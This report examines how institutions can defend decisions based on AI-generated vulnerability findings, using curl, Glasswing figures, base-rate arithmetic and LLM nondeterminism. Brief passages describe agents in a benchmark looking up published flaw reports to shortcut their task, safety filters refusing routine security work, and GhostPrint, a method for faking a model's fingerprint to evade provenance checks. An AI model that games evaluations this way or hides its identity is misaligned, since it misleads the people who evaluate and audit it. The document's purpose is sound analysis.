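# Making decisions based on AI security findings defensible to auditors and courts

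## What AI security findings are and who later examines the decisions

An AI security finding is a statement, generated by an AI model, that a computer system has or does not have a particular weakness. Banks, software companies and government agencies now receive large numbers of these findings from language models that read source code, probe running systems and sort alarms. They then install a fix, sign a declaration that a system is secure, or conclude that nothing needs doing. Months or years later, somebody who took no part in the decision, perhaps an auditor or a judge, may ask whether it was sound. A decision is defensible if the institution can still explain it and support it with evidence at that point, even if it turned out badly.

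The weakness is usually a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that an attacker could use. Many publicly known vulnerabilities have an entry in a shared catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, and security staff call these entries CVEs. A flaw in software that a bank wrote for its own use normally has no CVE, so the bank's own files may contain the only description of it.

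### Four kinds of finding

When an AI model reports a flaw, it points to a place in the code or configuration and explains how an attacker could use it. At first, this is only a hypothesis. The glossary in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a "candidate" as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the company's Claude models produce, before anyone has triaged it. Triage means sorting findings into those to act on, study further or close.

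A severity rating is a judgement of how much harm a flaw could do, usually on a scale from low to critical. Anthropic records up to three ratings for the same flaw: Claude's, that of an outside security firm, and that of the maintainer, the person or group that looks after the software. These ratings can differ. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Anthropic concedes some maintainers consider the ratings they receive inflated. Severity is difficult to rate partly because harm depends on where the software runs and what an intruder could reach from there, which a model cannot determine from the code alone.

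An alert verdict is a model's judgment of whether an event that set off an alarm in monitoring software points to a real problem. The event might be an employee's account logging in from a new country at three in the morning.

A clean result is a statement that the model looked for weaknesses and found none. It is the hardest of the four to check because no single test can confirm an absence, whereas a tester can confirm a reported flaw by triggering it. The value of a clean result depends on which version of the system the model examined, which parts it covered and how thoroughly it searched.

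### Three decisions and how they go wrong

An invented bank shows how findings become decisions. It uses a language model to scan its systems, and three of the results matter later.

- **Finding A** is a reported flaw in a payments service that would let a stranger in without a password. The bank's engineers build a working test, the test confirms the flaw, and the bank patches it within four days.
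- **Scan B** is a clean result for the online banking platform. The bank relies on it for its annual certification, a signed statement to its regulator that its security meets a stated requirement.
- **Finding C** is a flaw in an internal file-transfer server, which the model rates as low risk. An analyst agrees and closes it. Eight months later attackers exploit it.

The bank has decided to patch, to certify, and not to escalate the finding to anyone with the authority to order action or disclosure.

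Patching can go wrong in several ways, even though it looks like the safe choice. If the finding is false, the bank has changed a working system for nothing. If the bank waits too long, attackers may exploit the flaw first, and a published fix can help them. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that Google's researchers found hackers getting better at using AI to scan patches and exploit critical flaws. The patch can also break something else.

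A run of outages in November 2026 brought that last risk to public attention. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said patching for flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, had left some systems unable to come back up, including at the National Security Agency (NSA). The evidence linking the banks' problems to patching is less direct. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug for its delayed transactions. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team who linked the banks' problems to patching. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays, without having verified it, a Washington Sun report that makes the same link, based on three unnamed people who described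 private talks between bank executives and members of Congress.

Patches can plausibly cause outages, whatever the cause at any one bank. In Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), a security executive says that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without the full cycle of testing. Another executive told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees the recommendation but not the other systems that the patch touches. To answer a complaint about an outage, the bank would therefore need to show what it tested before installing the fix, as well as that finding A was real. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026), a law firm's memo, says that successful patching requires a complete and current inventory of devices and applications, enough trained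 staff to test and install patches on time, and tracking that exposes gaps.

A certification can be wrong because the model missed a flaw or because the signed statement covers more than the scan did. Suppose scan B covered the online banking platform's public website but not the servers behind it. A certification of the whole platform could then be false even if the clean result is accurate. Because a regulator or customer relies on the signature, the problem is then a misstatement as well as a security gap.

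Often only the analyst sees a decision not to escalate a finding. The decision may also be wrong in a way that reviewing findings one at a time will not reveal. Banks that tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026 and at first gave only to selected organisations, found that it was expert at chaining lower-risk flaws into a high-risk one, several people told Reuters (*Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes*, 2026). Finding C could deserve its low rating on its own but be dangerous when combined with two other low-rated flaws on neighbouring machines. Escalating everything would not solve this, because one source said the model was uncovering several hundred to thousands of low-to-moderate flaws.

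### Why the question became pressing in 2026

According to *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026), the tracking site CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 new CVEs in 2026 by 14 November, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, put the figure above 100,000, and one of its directors attributes most of the new CVEs to AI-assisted searching. Stanciuc cites figures showing that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier.

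Attackers use very few of these flaws. Reuters reports that VulnCheck knew of 1,363 exploited flaws out of roughly 100,000, and that the share has held steady at about 1.4 per cent. An institution can therefore leave many flaws open for a while without being careless. But it has to choose which ones, and if attackers exploit one, it will have to explain why it left that flaw open.

AI models have also found far more flaws than maintainers have fixed. The best public figures come from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gave outside organisations access to Mythos, and from Anthropic's dashboard tracking what its models find in open-source software. As of 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) counted 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic and those firms had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers. Anthropic sent 3,225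 of these directly, and some of those may be false. Maintainers had released fixes for 629.

In May the same dashboard had shown 1,596 flaws reported and 97 patched. Coopersmith (2026) shared these figures with a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. In just over five months, the patched share doubled from about 6 to about 12 per cent, while the number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460.

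VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower count of 217 fixes because it uses the findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Cornelißen compared the two counts and found that the 629 fixes include these 217, so the larger number is the better measure of fixes released. Neither count includes what companies such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly repair in their own products, and a released fix protects only those who install it. The obstacle is people's time. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings.

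By May 2026, some banks were patching flaws in days that they might once have left for weeks, according to Reuters. Bank of America assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had exposed, as Forlini notes. *Wall Street Watchdogs Pause Some Cyber Exams After Mythos Shock* (Noonan, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, paused some cyber-related examinations of the largest banks that month so that the banks could strengthen their systems. The report relies on unnamed sources, who added that examiners were still working with the banks on cyber issues and that a delay did not mean less oversight. Some of the largest banks still made many hurried decisions while these examinations were paused, and any review of those decisions will have to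 rely on whatever records the banks kept.

### Who examines the decision, and what each reviewer asks

Five kinds of reviewer may look at a decision such as the closing of finding C, and each starts from a different question.

| Reviewer | Who that is | Main question | Applied to finding C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | An employee of the bank who is independent of the security team | Did the control operate? | Did an analyst review C before closing it, as the bank's procedure requires? |
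| Outside assessor | A firm that tests security against a published standard | Does the evidence meet the requirement? | Did the bank's scanning and follow-up include the server with C on it? |
| Bank examiner | A government supervisor's employee who inspects the bank | Does the bank manage this risk soundly? | How many findings like C does the bank close, and who checks the closures? |
| Enforcement staff | A regulator's investigators and lawyers | Did the bank break a rule or make a false statement? | Did the bank certify its security while C was open? |
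| Civil court | A judge or jury in a lawsuit, for instance by customers | Was this reasonable given what the bank knew? | What did the bank know about C on the day it closed it, and what would a careful bank have done? |

The same facts can satisfy one of these reviewers and not another. If the analyst followed the bank's procedure exactly, the internal auditor may have little to object to. A court could still decide that the procedure was careless, perhaps because it allowed one person to close a finding based on the model's rating alone. Auditors and examiners often work from samples, so most of the closed findings they see never caused any trouble. Enforcement staff and courts tend to get involved after a breach, when they already know which of several thousand closed findings mattered. The bank didn't know this when it closed C, and only a record from that time can show how the finding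 looked then.

Examiners were changing their practice throughout 2026. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that by October three top US regulators, among them the Federal Reserve, were questioning banks about advanced AI, including whether they use AI agents in cyber defence and can control them. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes questions and document requests that state agencies, which supervise about 79 per cent of US banks, can use to inspect AI.

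Other changes point towards lighter inspection. Sanneh (2026), in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*, reports that in August the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told their examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and limited how far back they look. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing AI-related risks, wants regulators to drop policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The limits on looking back do not bind a court or a customer who sues, so they should give a bank little comfort.

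The evidence is itself dangerous because a list of unpatched flaws would help an attacker as well as an examiner. The OCC's *Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Handling of Highly Sensitive Information* (2026) describes procedures that allow examiners to read highly sensitive material at the bank instead of transferring it to agency systems. The agencies still keep access to this material throughout an examination (Federal Reserve, 2026), so the need for secrecy does not justify a bank's failure to keep such a list.

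### Provenance, replay and rerun

Whichever reviewer comes, the bank will have to show where a finding came from and what the model reported at the time.

Provenance is the record of which model, input, settings, tools and people produced a finding. Anthropic's dashboard offers a partial example. Anthropic explains that for each finding it seals a document that includes the exact version of the software examined, the location of the flaw, the time of discovery, the severity ratings and the steps to reproduce the problem. An outsider who later receives that document could test whether the flaw was real. However, the list of contents does not mention the model's version, instructions or settings, so the outsider could not tell from it how the model arrived at the finding. That gap might matter little for finding A, which a working test confirmed. For scan B, where there is no flaw to reproduce,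 the account of how the model searched is most of the evidence.

Replay means reading the record of what the model received and what it returned. Rerun means giving the model the same input again and comparing the new output with the old. A rerun may produce a different output, so it cannot establish what the model returned the first time. If the invented bank reruns finding C after the attack and the model now rates it as high risk, that does not prove the analyst ignored a high rating eight months earlier. The bank needs the replay to learn what the analyst had on the screen.

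## Checking whether a finding is real

A replay of finding C would show what the analyst had on the screen, but not whether the model was right about the server. To check that, the bank needs evidence from outside the model's output, and some kinds are much stronger than others.

### Asking the model, then asking another one

The model's own confidence is the weakest evidence that a finding is real. In May 2026 Daniel Stenberg, a maintainer of curl, free software that many programs use to transfer data, described how Mythos had examined curl's code and reported five "confirmed" flaws. That label was itself part of the model's output and had no more support than the rest. Cornelißen recounts that after hours of checking, only one low-severity vulnerability remained. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that three of the other four were false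 and one was a bug with no bearing on security.

The bank can give a model's confidence label some weight if it records how often findings with that label prove real. If the bank has tested 200 findings that the model labeled certain and 190 were real, that record is some evidence that the next finding with that label is real, at least for the same model on similar code.

Asking a second model to review a finding takes little effort and filters out some noise. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe giving each bug report to a fresh Mythos agent and asking it to "confirm if it's real and interesting", which weeded out flaws that were valid but trivial. But similar models tend to make the same mistakes. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to attack the claim,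 unanimously endorsed a nonexistent flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, which a single test disproved.

If each of 80 agents independently had a 90 per cent chance of falling for the false claim, all of them would fall for it only about once in 4,600 attempts. These agents therefore almost certainly shared an error. An auditor who reads that 80 reviewers agreed should treat them as closer to one reviewer. The method in *Refute-or-Promote* adds a critic built on a different model, which may catch errors specific to the first model, but it still ends with a test.

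### Expert review

A human expert can notice things that a model overlooks, such as a second safeguard elsewhere in the system. In early figures, experts and Claude agreed very often. Carlini and colleagues report that outside contractors reviewed 198 vulnerability reports and gave the same severity rating as Claude in 89 per cent of them, and a rating within one level of Claude's in 98 per cent.

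Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports a less favourable result from a larger count a few weeks later. By late May, reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 findings that Mythos rated high or critical. They judged 1,587 of these real (90.6 per cent) but only 1,094 high or critical (62.4 per cent), so they gave nearly a third of the real flaws a lower rating than Mythos had. The two results are hard to reconcile, and the second deserves more weight because it covers almost nine times as many findings.

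Maintainers lower the severity ratings further. Garrity looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which has a commercial interest here, but the ratings come from Anthropic's own ledger. Maintainers know how people use their software, which may explain part of the gap.

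Precision, the share of findings that reviewers judge real, depends on what "real" means. Anthropic's figure had risen to 94.2 per cent by November. VulnCheck doubts it because the ledger also lists 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings. The objection about duplicates is weaker than it looks, because Anthropic's glossary defines a "duplicate" as the same bug as another of the company's own findings. Counting the bug twice exaggerates the number of flaws but does not make the finding false.

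Coverage is a bigger problem. Cornelißen points out that the rate describes only the findings that outside firms reviewed, about 17 per cent of the total. Anthropic sends the most severe findings to reviewers first, so the reviewed findings are not a random sample, and the rate may not hold for the rest.

Reports that skip review give some idea of how much difference review makes. VulnCheck says that of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, curl's maintainers rejected 19 as vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Cornelißen could not verify the count of 19, which comes from a LinkedIn post by Stenberg. If it is right, six of the 25 assessed reports, about a quarter, described a vulnerability. Part of the gap between that and 94.2 per cent exists because Anthropic's rate includes real bugs that a maintainer won't fix, for example because they fall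 outside what the software is meant to defend against.

An expert who agrees with a finding has found no mistake in the model's argument, but has not necessarily confirmed that the flaw exists in the running system. Agreement is also weaker evidence if the expert saw the model's rating before forming a view. In the invented bank, the analyst who closed finding C read the model's explanation and its low rating on the same screen, agreed with both, and ran no test. Hiding the rating until the analyst had recorded their own would have taken almost no effort.

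### Triggering the flaw in an isolated copy

Testing a finding settles many questions that experts could otherwise only argue about. The tester sets up a copy of the system, isolated from the internet and from live machines, carries out the attack described in the finding, and checks whether the predicted result occurs.

This kind of check works best for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes data where it should not. The tool AddressSanitizer monitors a program's memory as it runs and reports these errors. Carlini and colleagues write that such tools "perfectly separate real bugs from hallucinations". They sent Firefox's makers 112 bugs found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them proved real.

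Finding A is harder to check because nothing crashes when a stranger gets in without a password. The invented bank's engineers therefore write down in advance that the test succeeds only if the isolated copy returns a made-up customer's record to someone who gave no password. They also send a request that the copy should refuse even if the finding is true. If the copy accepts that request too, somebody has probably switched off its password checks for convenience, and the test would have seemed to confirm the finding even if it were false.

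A successful test shows that the flaw exists in that copy, but not how much it matters. For example, Mythos found a 16-year-old memory error that could crash FFmpeg, a program that processes video. Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to do much more with the error, so they did not consider it critical. The copy may also differ from the live system in its version or settings, so the engineers need to compare the two.

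A test that fails to trigger the flaw proves less than one that succeeds. The finding may be false, but the flaw may also depend on timing or on a setting missing from the copy of the system being tested, or the test itself may be faulty.

The bank can't run such an experiment on an alert verdict, because the event is over, but it can compare the verdict with a source that the model did not use. For example, if an employee's account logged in from abroad at three in the morning, somebody can call the employee.

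### Running the same test after the patch

The strongest evidence is a test that succeeds on the unpatched copy and fails on a copy that differs only in having the patch. Together, the two results show that the flaw was there and that the patch closed this way of reaching it.

The invented bank runs this pair of tests for finding A and also checks that an ordinary customer can log in. Without the login check, a patch that stopped the payments service from starting would appear to fix the flaw, because an attack can't succeed against a service that isn't running. The patch may still block one route to the flaw and miss another, and testing on a copy doesn't show whether the engineers installed the patch on every live server.

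If a finding comes without a test that triggers the flaw, an auditor has nothing to rerun. In the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a US government contest for automated security systems, the teams produced 11 patches for real flaws in Java programs. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* notes that three of them came without such a test. Those three patches may be correct, but an auditor would have to rely on someone's reading of the code.

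### Why most reports can be false even when the model is good

False reports take up reviewers' time, as they did at curl. From April 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting vulnerabilities. It paid over $100,000 and turned up 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's figures, compiled by the website CoClaw. But by early July 2025, only about 5 per cent of that year's submissions were genuine, as people sent in unchecked AI-written reports. Three or four members of the seven-person team each spent 30 minutes to three hours on every report. At one genuine report in 20, the team spent roughly 30 to 240 person-hours reviewing reports for each real vulnerability.

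Stenberg first tried a form that asked reporters to declare their use of AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, this worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting they had used AI. He then tried bans, followed by public shaming. The project ended the bounty at the end of January 2026.

The reports then improved quickly. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that reports were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, that nearly all of them showed signs of AI help, and that 15 to 16 per cent were confirmed vulnerabilities. Most reports still did not describe a vulnerability, though many of these described genuine bugs. Curl had stopped paying for reports at about the same time as the models improved, so these figures do not show how much each change contributed.

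Even a good model can have low precision when most components are sound. Suppose the bank examines 10,000 components, of which 2 per cent have a flaw. The model catches 90 per cent of the flawed ones and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Sound | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

Only 180 of the 670 flagged components have a flaw, so about 27 per cent of the reports are real. In general, if *b* is the share of components with a flaw, *d* the share of those that the model catches and *f* the share of sound components that it wrongly flags, then

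precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

If the model caught every flaw, precision would rise only to 29 per cent, whereas if it wrongly flagged 0.5 per cent of sound components instead of 5 per cent, precision would reach 79 per cent. A triggering test is valuable because it reduces the 490 false alarms, which are the main reason precision is low.

*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) examined false alarms in real projects. The study sampled up to 300 warnings from each tool on each project, 6,442 in all, and used OpenAI's coding model Codex to judge them. A high share of the warnings from tools built on language models were false. Traditional tools often produced far more warnings, most of them also false. One traditional tool, CodeQL, gave 6,345 warnings of a single type about one program, and an estimated 76 per cent were wrong. Because Codex is itself a language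 model, its judgments have the same weakness as any second-model check. The study also appeared before Mythos. Its results give a bank good reason to measure its own tool's false-alarm rate rather than rely on the study's figures.

### What a clean result is worth

In the same table, 20 of the 9,330 components that the model did not flag have a flaw, or about 0.2 per cent. Before the scan, any one component had a 2 per cent chance of being flawed, so a clean result makes a flaw about nine times less likely.

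A certification usually covers a whole platform, though, and the chance of a missed flaw grows with the number of components. If scan B clears 400 components, each with an independent 0.2 per cent chance of a missed flaw, the probability that at least one has a flaw is about 55 per cent. The bank could truthfully say that any given component is very probably sound, but not that the whole platform is.

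The 0.2 per cent also assumes that the model catches 90 per cent of flaws. If it catches half, 100 flawed components go unflagged and the figure rises to 1.1 per cent. The bank can measure the model's precision by checking the flags, but it cannot measure the detection rate from the flags because nobody has seen the missed flaws. The 2 per cent is a guess for the same reason.

The organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge avoided this problem by planting the flaws themselves. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran the contest from 2023 to 2025. *SoK* (2026), a systematic analysis of the contest, explains that teams built systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java projects without human help. For the final, the organisers inserted 70 flaws into 54 million lines of code, and DARPA reports that the teams found 54 of the flaws and patched 43.

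In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, the teams together found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 per cent) and patched 43 (61 per cent). DARPA's written results give 86 and 68 per cent, apparently because they use a different denominator. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care* counts 63 challenges, and 54 out of 63 is 86 per cent. The teams therefore missed either 14 or 23 per cent of the planted flaws, depending on the count, even in a contest designed to measure detection. Because these totals combine all the teams' results, a bank that runs one system should expect to miss at least as large a share. The teams also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, but it is unknown how many others they missed.

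Anthropic reports that language models found under 20 per cent of the vulnerabilities in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 and over 85 per cent in 2026. But Carlini and colleagues warn that when a test uses flaws that are already public, a model may just remember the answer. It cannot have read about an undiscovered flaw in the bank's private code, so it may do worse there than on the benchmark.

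A bank can copy DARPA's method on a small scale by planting flaws in an isolated copy of its own software, or by giving the model an old version with a flaw the bank has since fixed. If the model finds 18 out of 20 flaws, its measured detection rate is 90 per cent, but with so few trials the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. In the worked example, the share of unflagged components with a flaw would then be between about 0.03 and 0.7 per cent, which is a wide range but far better than no measurement. The planted flaws should include some like finding A, since a model that is excellent at spotting memory errors may be poor at spotting a missing password check.

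How hard the model searched also matters. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, before they found their most serious flaw, which was 27 years old. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run that would be. Two runs of the same model can produce different results, so one clean run of scan B would be weak evidence.

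A clean result also goes out of date when a better model arrives, even if the bank changes nothing. Anthropic reports that Mozilla used Mythos to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. In May, Mythos's five reports on curl yielded one minor vulnerability. In October, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) announced a release that fixed 22, one of them serious enough for the project to bring the release forward. Some of these may have entered the code after May, so Mythos did not necessarily miss them all. Even so, it would have been wrong to conclude from the May result that curl was nearly free of flaws.

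### Checking thousands of findings

A security team may reasonably object that it cannot do all this for every finding. In 2025, curl's team spent between 1.5 and 12 hours of staff time on each report. At that rate, 5,000 findings would take 7,500 to 60,000 hours. Cornelißen's project cross-checks every AI finding before reporting it. Cornelißen had handled 120 findings and concedes that the checking limits the volume.

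The usual reply is to check findings more carefully when the consequences are greater, and Anthropic and curl already do this. Anthropic gives severe findings to human reviewers first, and its *OSS Scanner* (2026) sends reports that no human has reviewed only to projects that sign up for them. Since 26 October, curl has accepted reports of low and medium severity only in public, so its security team doesn't have to handle them confidentially. Automation also helps. In the AI Cyber Challenge, each successful task, such as a triggering test or a patch, cost about $152. At that price, 5,000 successful tasks would cost $760,000. A large bank can afford that, but its systems may be harder to copy and run than the contest's open-source projects.

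Grading is unreliable if it depends on the model's own rating, because that rating also needs checking. Finding C got little attention because the model rated it low. The bank should grade by facts that it knows and the model may not: what data the server holds, which other machines it can reach, and whether outsiders can connect to it. A file-transfer server that exchanges data with the payments system would then get a triggering test whatever the model's rating, while an isolated training machine might get only a second model's opinion.

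The bank can monitor the lightly checked findings by sampling them. If it picks 60 closed findings at random, checks them fully and finds every closure correct, it can be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 5 per cent of all its closures are wrong. With 3,000 closures, that allows for nearly 150 mistakes. A sample of 300 without an error would lower the limit to about 30. Random sampling measures the overall error rate, but it would probably have missed finding C, so the servers that could do the most harm need separate checks.

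## Repeating a model's result months later

A reviewer who doubts a closed finding may begin by asking the model again. The second answer will often differ from the first, even if nobody at the bank made a mistake.

### Why the same prompt gives different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. If "low" has a 60 per cent chance of being the next word in a severity rating and "high" has 35 per cent, two runs on the same flaw could easily produce opposite ratings. The rest of each report would then build on its rating.

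An agent, a model that calls tools and picks its next step from the results, makes many decisions by random draw in a single scan. *Agentic Security* (2026) gives an upper limit on how often two scans can match. If each decision has at most a probability κ of recurring, two runs of *L* decisions agree throughout with a probability of at most κ^*L*. With κ at 99 per cent and 500 decisions, the probability of a full match is under 1 per cent. Two customers mentioned in the paper scanned unchanged code again with the same model version and got a different number of findings.

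Engineers can reduce this randomness by lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. At temperature zero, the software always takes the most likely token, so in theory the output never varies. Some current models don't allow temperature zero. According to Anthropic's *migration guide* for Claude Opus 5, any temperature other than the default returns an error, so a bank whose scanning procedure requires temperature zero can't follow it on that model.

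Outputs vary even at temperature zero because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 1,004 to 1,000, so adding 4 to 1,000 twice leaves 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A model performs huge numbers of additions for each token, and when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference in a sum can change which one the model chooses.

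The order of addition depends mostly on how busy the server is. Servers process several customers' requests together in a batch, and the software on the chips splits up its sums according to the size of the batch. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason that answers vary at temperature zero. An identical batch would give identical results, but a customer can't control who else is sending requests.

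In September 2025 the lab tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, a model with downloadable weights, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

That difference is harmless, but a similar one early in a security scan could change which part of the code the model examines next. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the problem is worst in models that reason at length before answering, because small rounding differences near the start can lead to different chains of thought. Changing the number or type of chips can have the same effect as changing the batch size.

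### Making outputs identical

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the affected routines so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. It measured the slowdown on a smaller model. A set of 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved version, still about 60 per cent longer than normal. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the fix into SGLang, an open-source program for running models.

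Work in 2026 has tried to reduce that overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) observes that most requests don't need identical outputs and enforces them only where somebody asks. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the overhead is then roughly proportional to the share of traffic that needs identical outputs. A bank could require them for its security scans without slowing its customer chatbot.

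*CoRun* (2026) pads the computations so that their shape doesn't depend on other requests. It ran 32 prompts on each of three models, first alone and then in a batch of 32, and got identical outputs. The outputs were at most eight tokens long, while the answers about Feynman took 103 tokens to diverge. But the test also required the probabilities of the chosen tokens to match exactly, which should expose many rounding differences before they change a word. *Vosti* (2026) adds that fixing the arithmetic isn't enough if the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results gives the routines different input.

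All of these methods require control over the server. A bank that runs a downloadable model on its own machines, and keeps the weights, the software and the same type of chip, could get an identical output years later. Many of the strongest models can only be rented, and a bank that uses one depends on what the provider offers.

### When the model or the system has changed

Providers eventually retire old models, and a request that names a retired model fails. The bank can then only rerun its prompt on a successor model, which tests the successor rather than the model that produced the original result.

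A model can also change while keeping its name. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes services whose behavior changes over time even though the provider considers the model unchanged. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI warns customers that identical requests may give slightly different outputs over time, and supplies a "system fingerprint", a code that helps them notice changes.

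Security results are also harder to repeat because providers screen requests that could help an attacker. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, its safety filters can decline a request to one model and, if the customer has set this up, pass it to another. Harmless security work can trigger the filters, and an Anthropic support page tells users of Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 to expect this often on routine security tasks. After one such switch, the service may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. The response names the model that answered, so a bank that records only the model it asked for may have the wrong one on file. Some testing tools automatically record which model produced each output, including one from Britain's AI Security Institute, according to its documentation, *Fallbacks*.

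Resellers of model access may serve a different model from the one they advertise. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models produced outputs statistically incompatible with the original weights. This doesn't prove that the 11 services cheated, because honest providers also change outputs through undisclosed settings and default instructions, as *API-TAIL* (2026) points out.

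Researchers have developed tests to identify the model behind a service. *One Token Is Enough* compares how often each one-word answer appears in response to trivial prompts. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks at which tools an agent calls. Its test detected the substitution of one model for another in all 630 pairs tried, but wrongly flagged 7 per cent of honest providers that had added their own instructions. A dishonest provider may be able to evade such tests. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) mentions a method, GhostPrint, that trains a weaker model to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

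These tests also identify only the model answering when the test is run. If the bank runs one in December, the result can't establish for certain which model produced a finding in April. To have evidence of that, the bank must run the test on the day of the scan and keep the result.

Even when the model is still available, it may not receive the same input. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* explains that a stored record of these models' reasoning works only in the account that produced it or a linked one. If an outside assessor resends the bank's stored conversation from the assessor's own account, the service removes the earlier reasoning and still returns an answer. The response lists what the service removed only if the assessor has turned on a particular option. Default settings also differ between models, so a request that doesn't specify an effort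 level runs at medium on Claude Opus 5.5 and at high on Fable 5.2.

With agents, the environment has usually changed too. Old versions of tools may no longer work, the bank has probably updated the system the agent examined, and information on the web has changed. In early trials for *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026), some agents looked up published reports of the flaws they were supposed to discover, and the team had to tell them not to browse. If the invented bank reruns finding C after the attack with an agent that can search the web, the agent may read about the attack and let that affect its rating of the flaw.

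### How far repeated scans agree

Several teams have run the same scan more than once on unchanged code. Their results leave little doubt that the list of findings varies between runs, though some of these teams sell rival products.

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) reports that three identical runs on one application gave 3, 6 and 11 findings. Semgrep sells a competing scanner, and its test used models that are now more than a year old. According to Semgrep, the results vary because an agent reading a large codebase has to summarise what it has seen and can lose details such as function names. Semgrep also notes that tracking software often treats a finding as fixed if it is absent from the latest scan, so a bank's official records could show a repair that nobody made.

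Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* describes the same problem in a much stronger model. Given the same prompt, Mythos varied in how many issues it reported and how it ranked their severity. Tenable, which sells scanners too, recommends conventional tools for audits and models for exploration.

The study with the most exact repeats is *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026), from IBM Research. The team ran IBM's own scanner ten times on an old version of Pillow, an image-handling library, using OpenAI's small model gpt-5-mini. Each run reported between 125 and 147 findings, but the ten runs together produced 243 different ones. Only 56 appeared in every run, and 55 appeared in just one. An auditor who compared only the totals would have missed most of this variation. The team didn't confirm the findings by testing, so many may be false.

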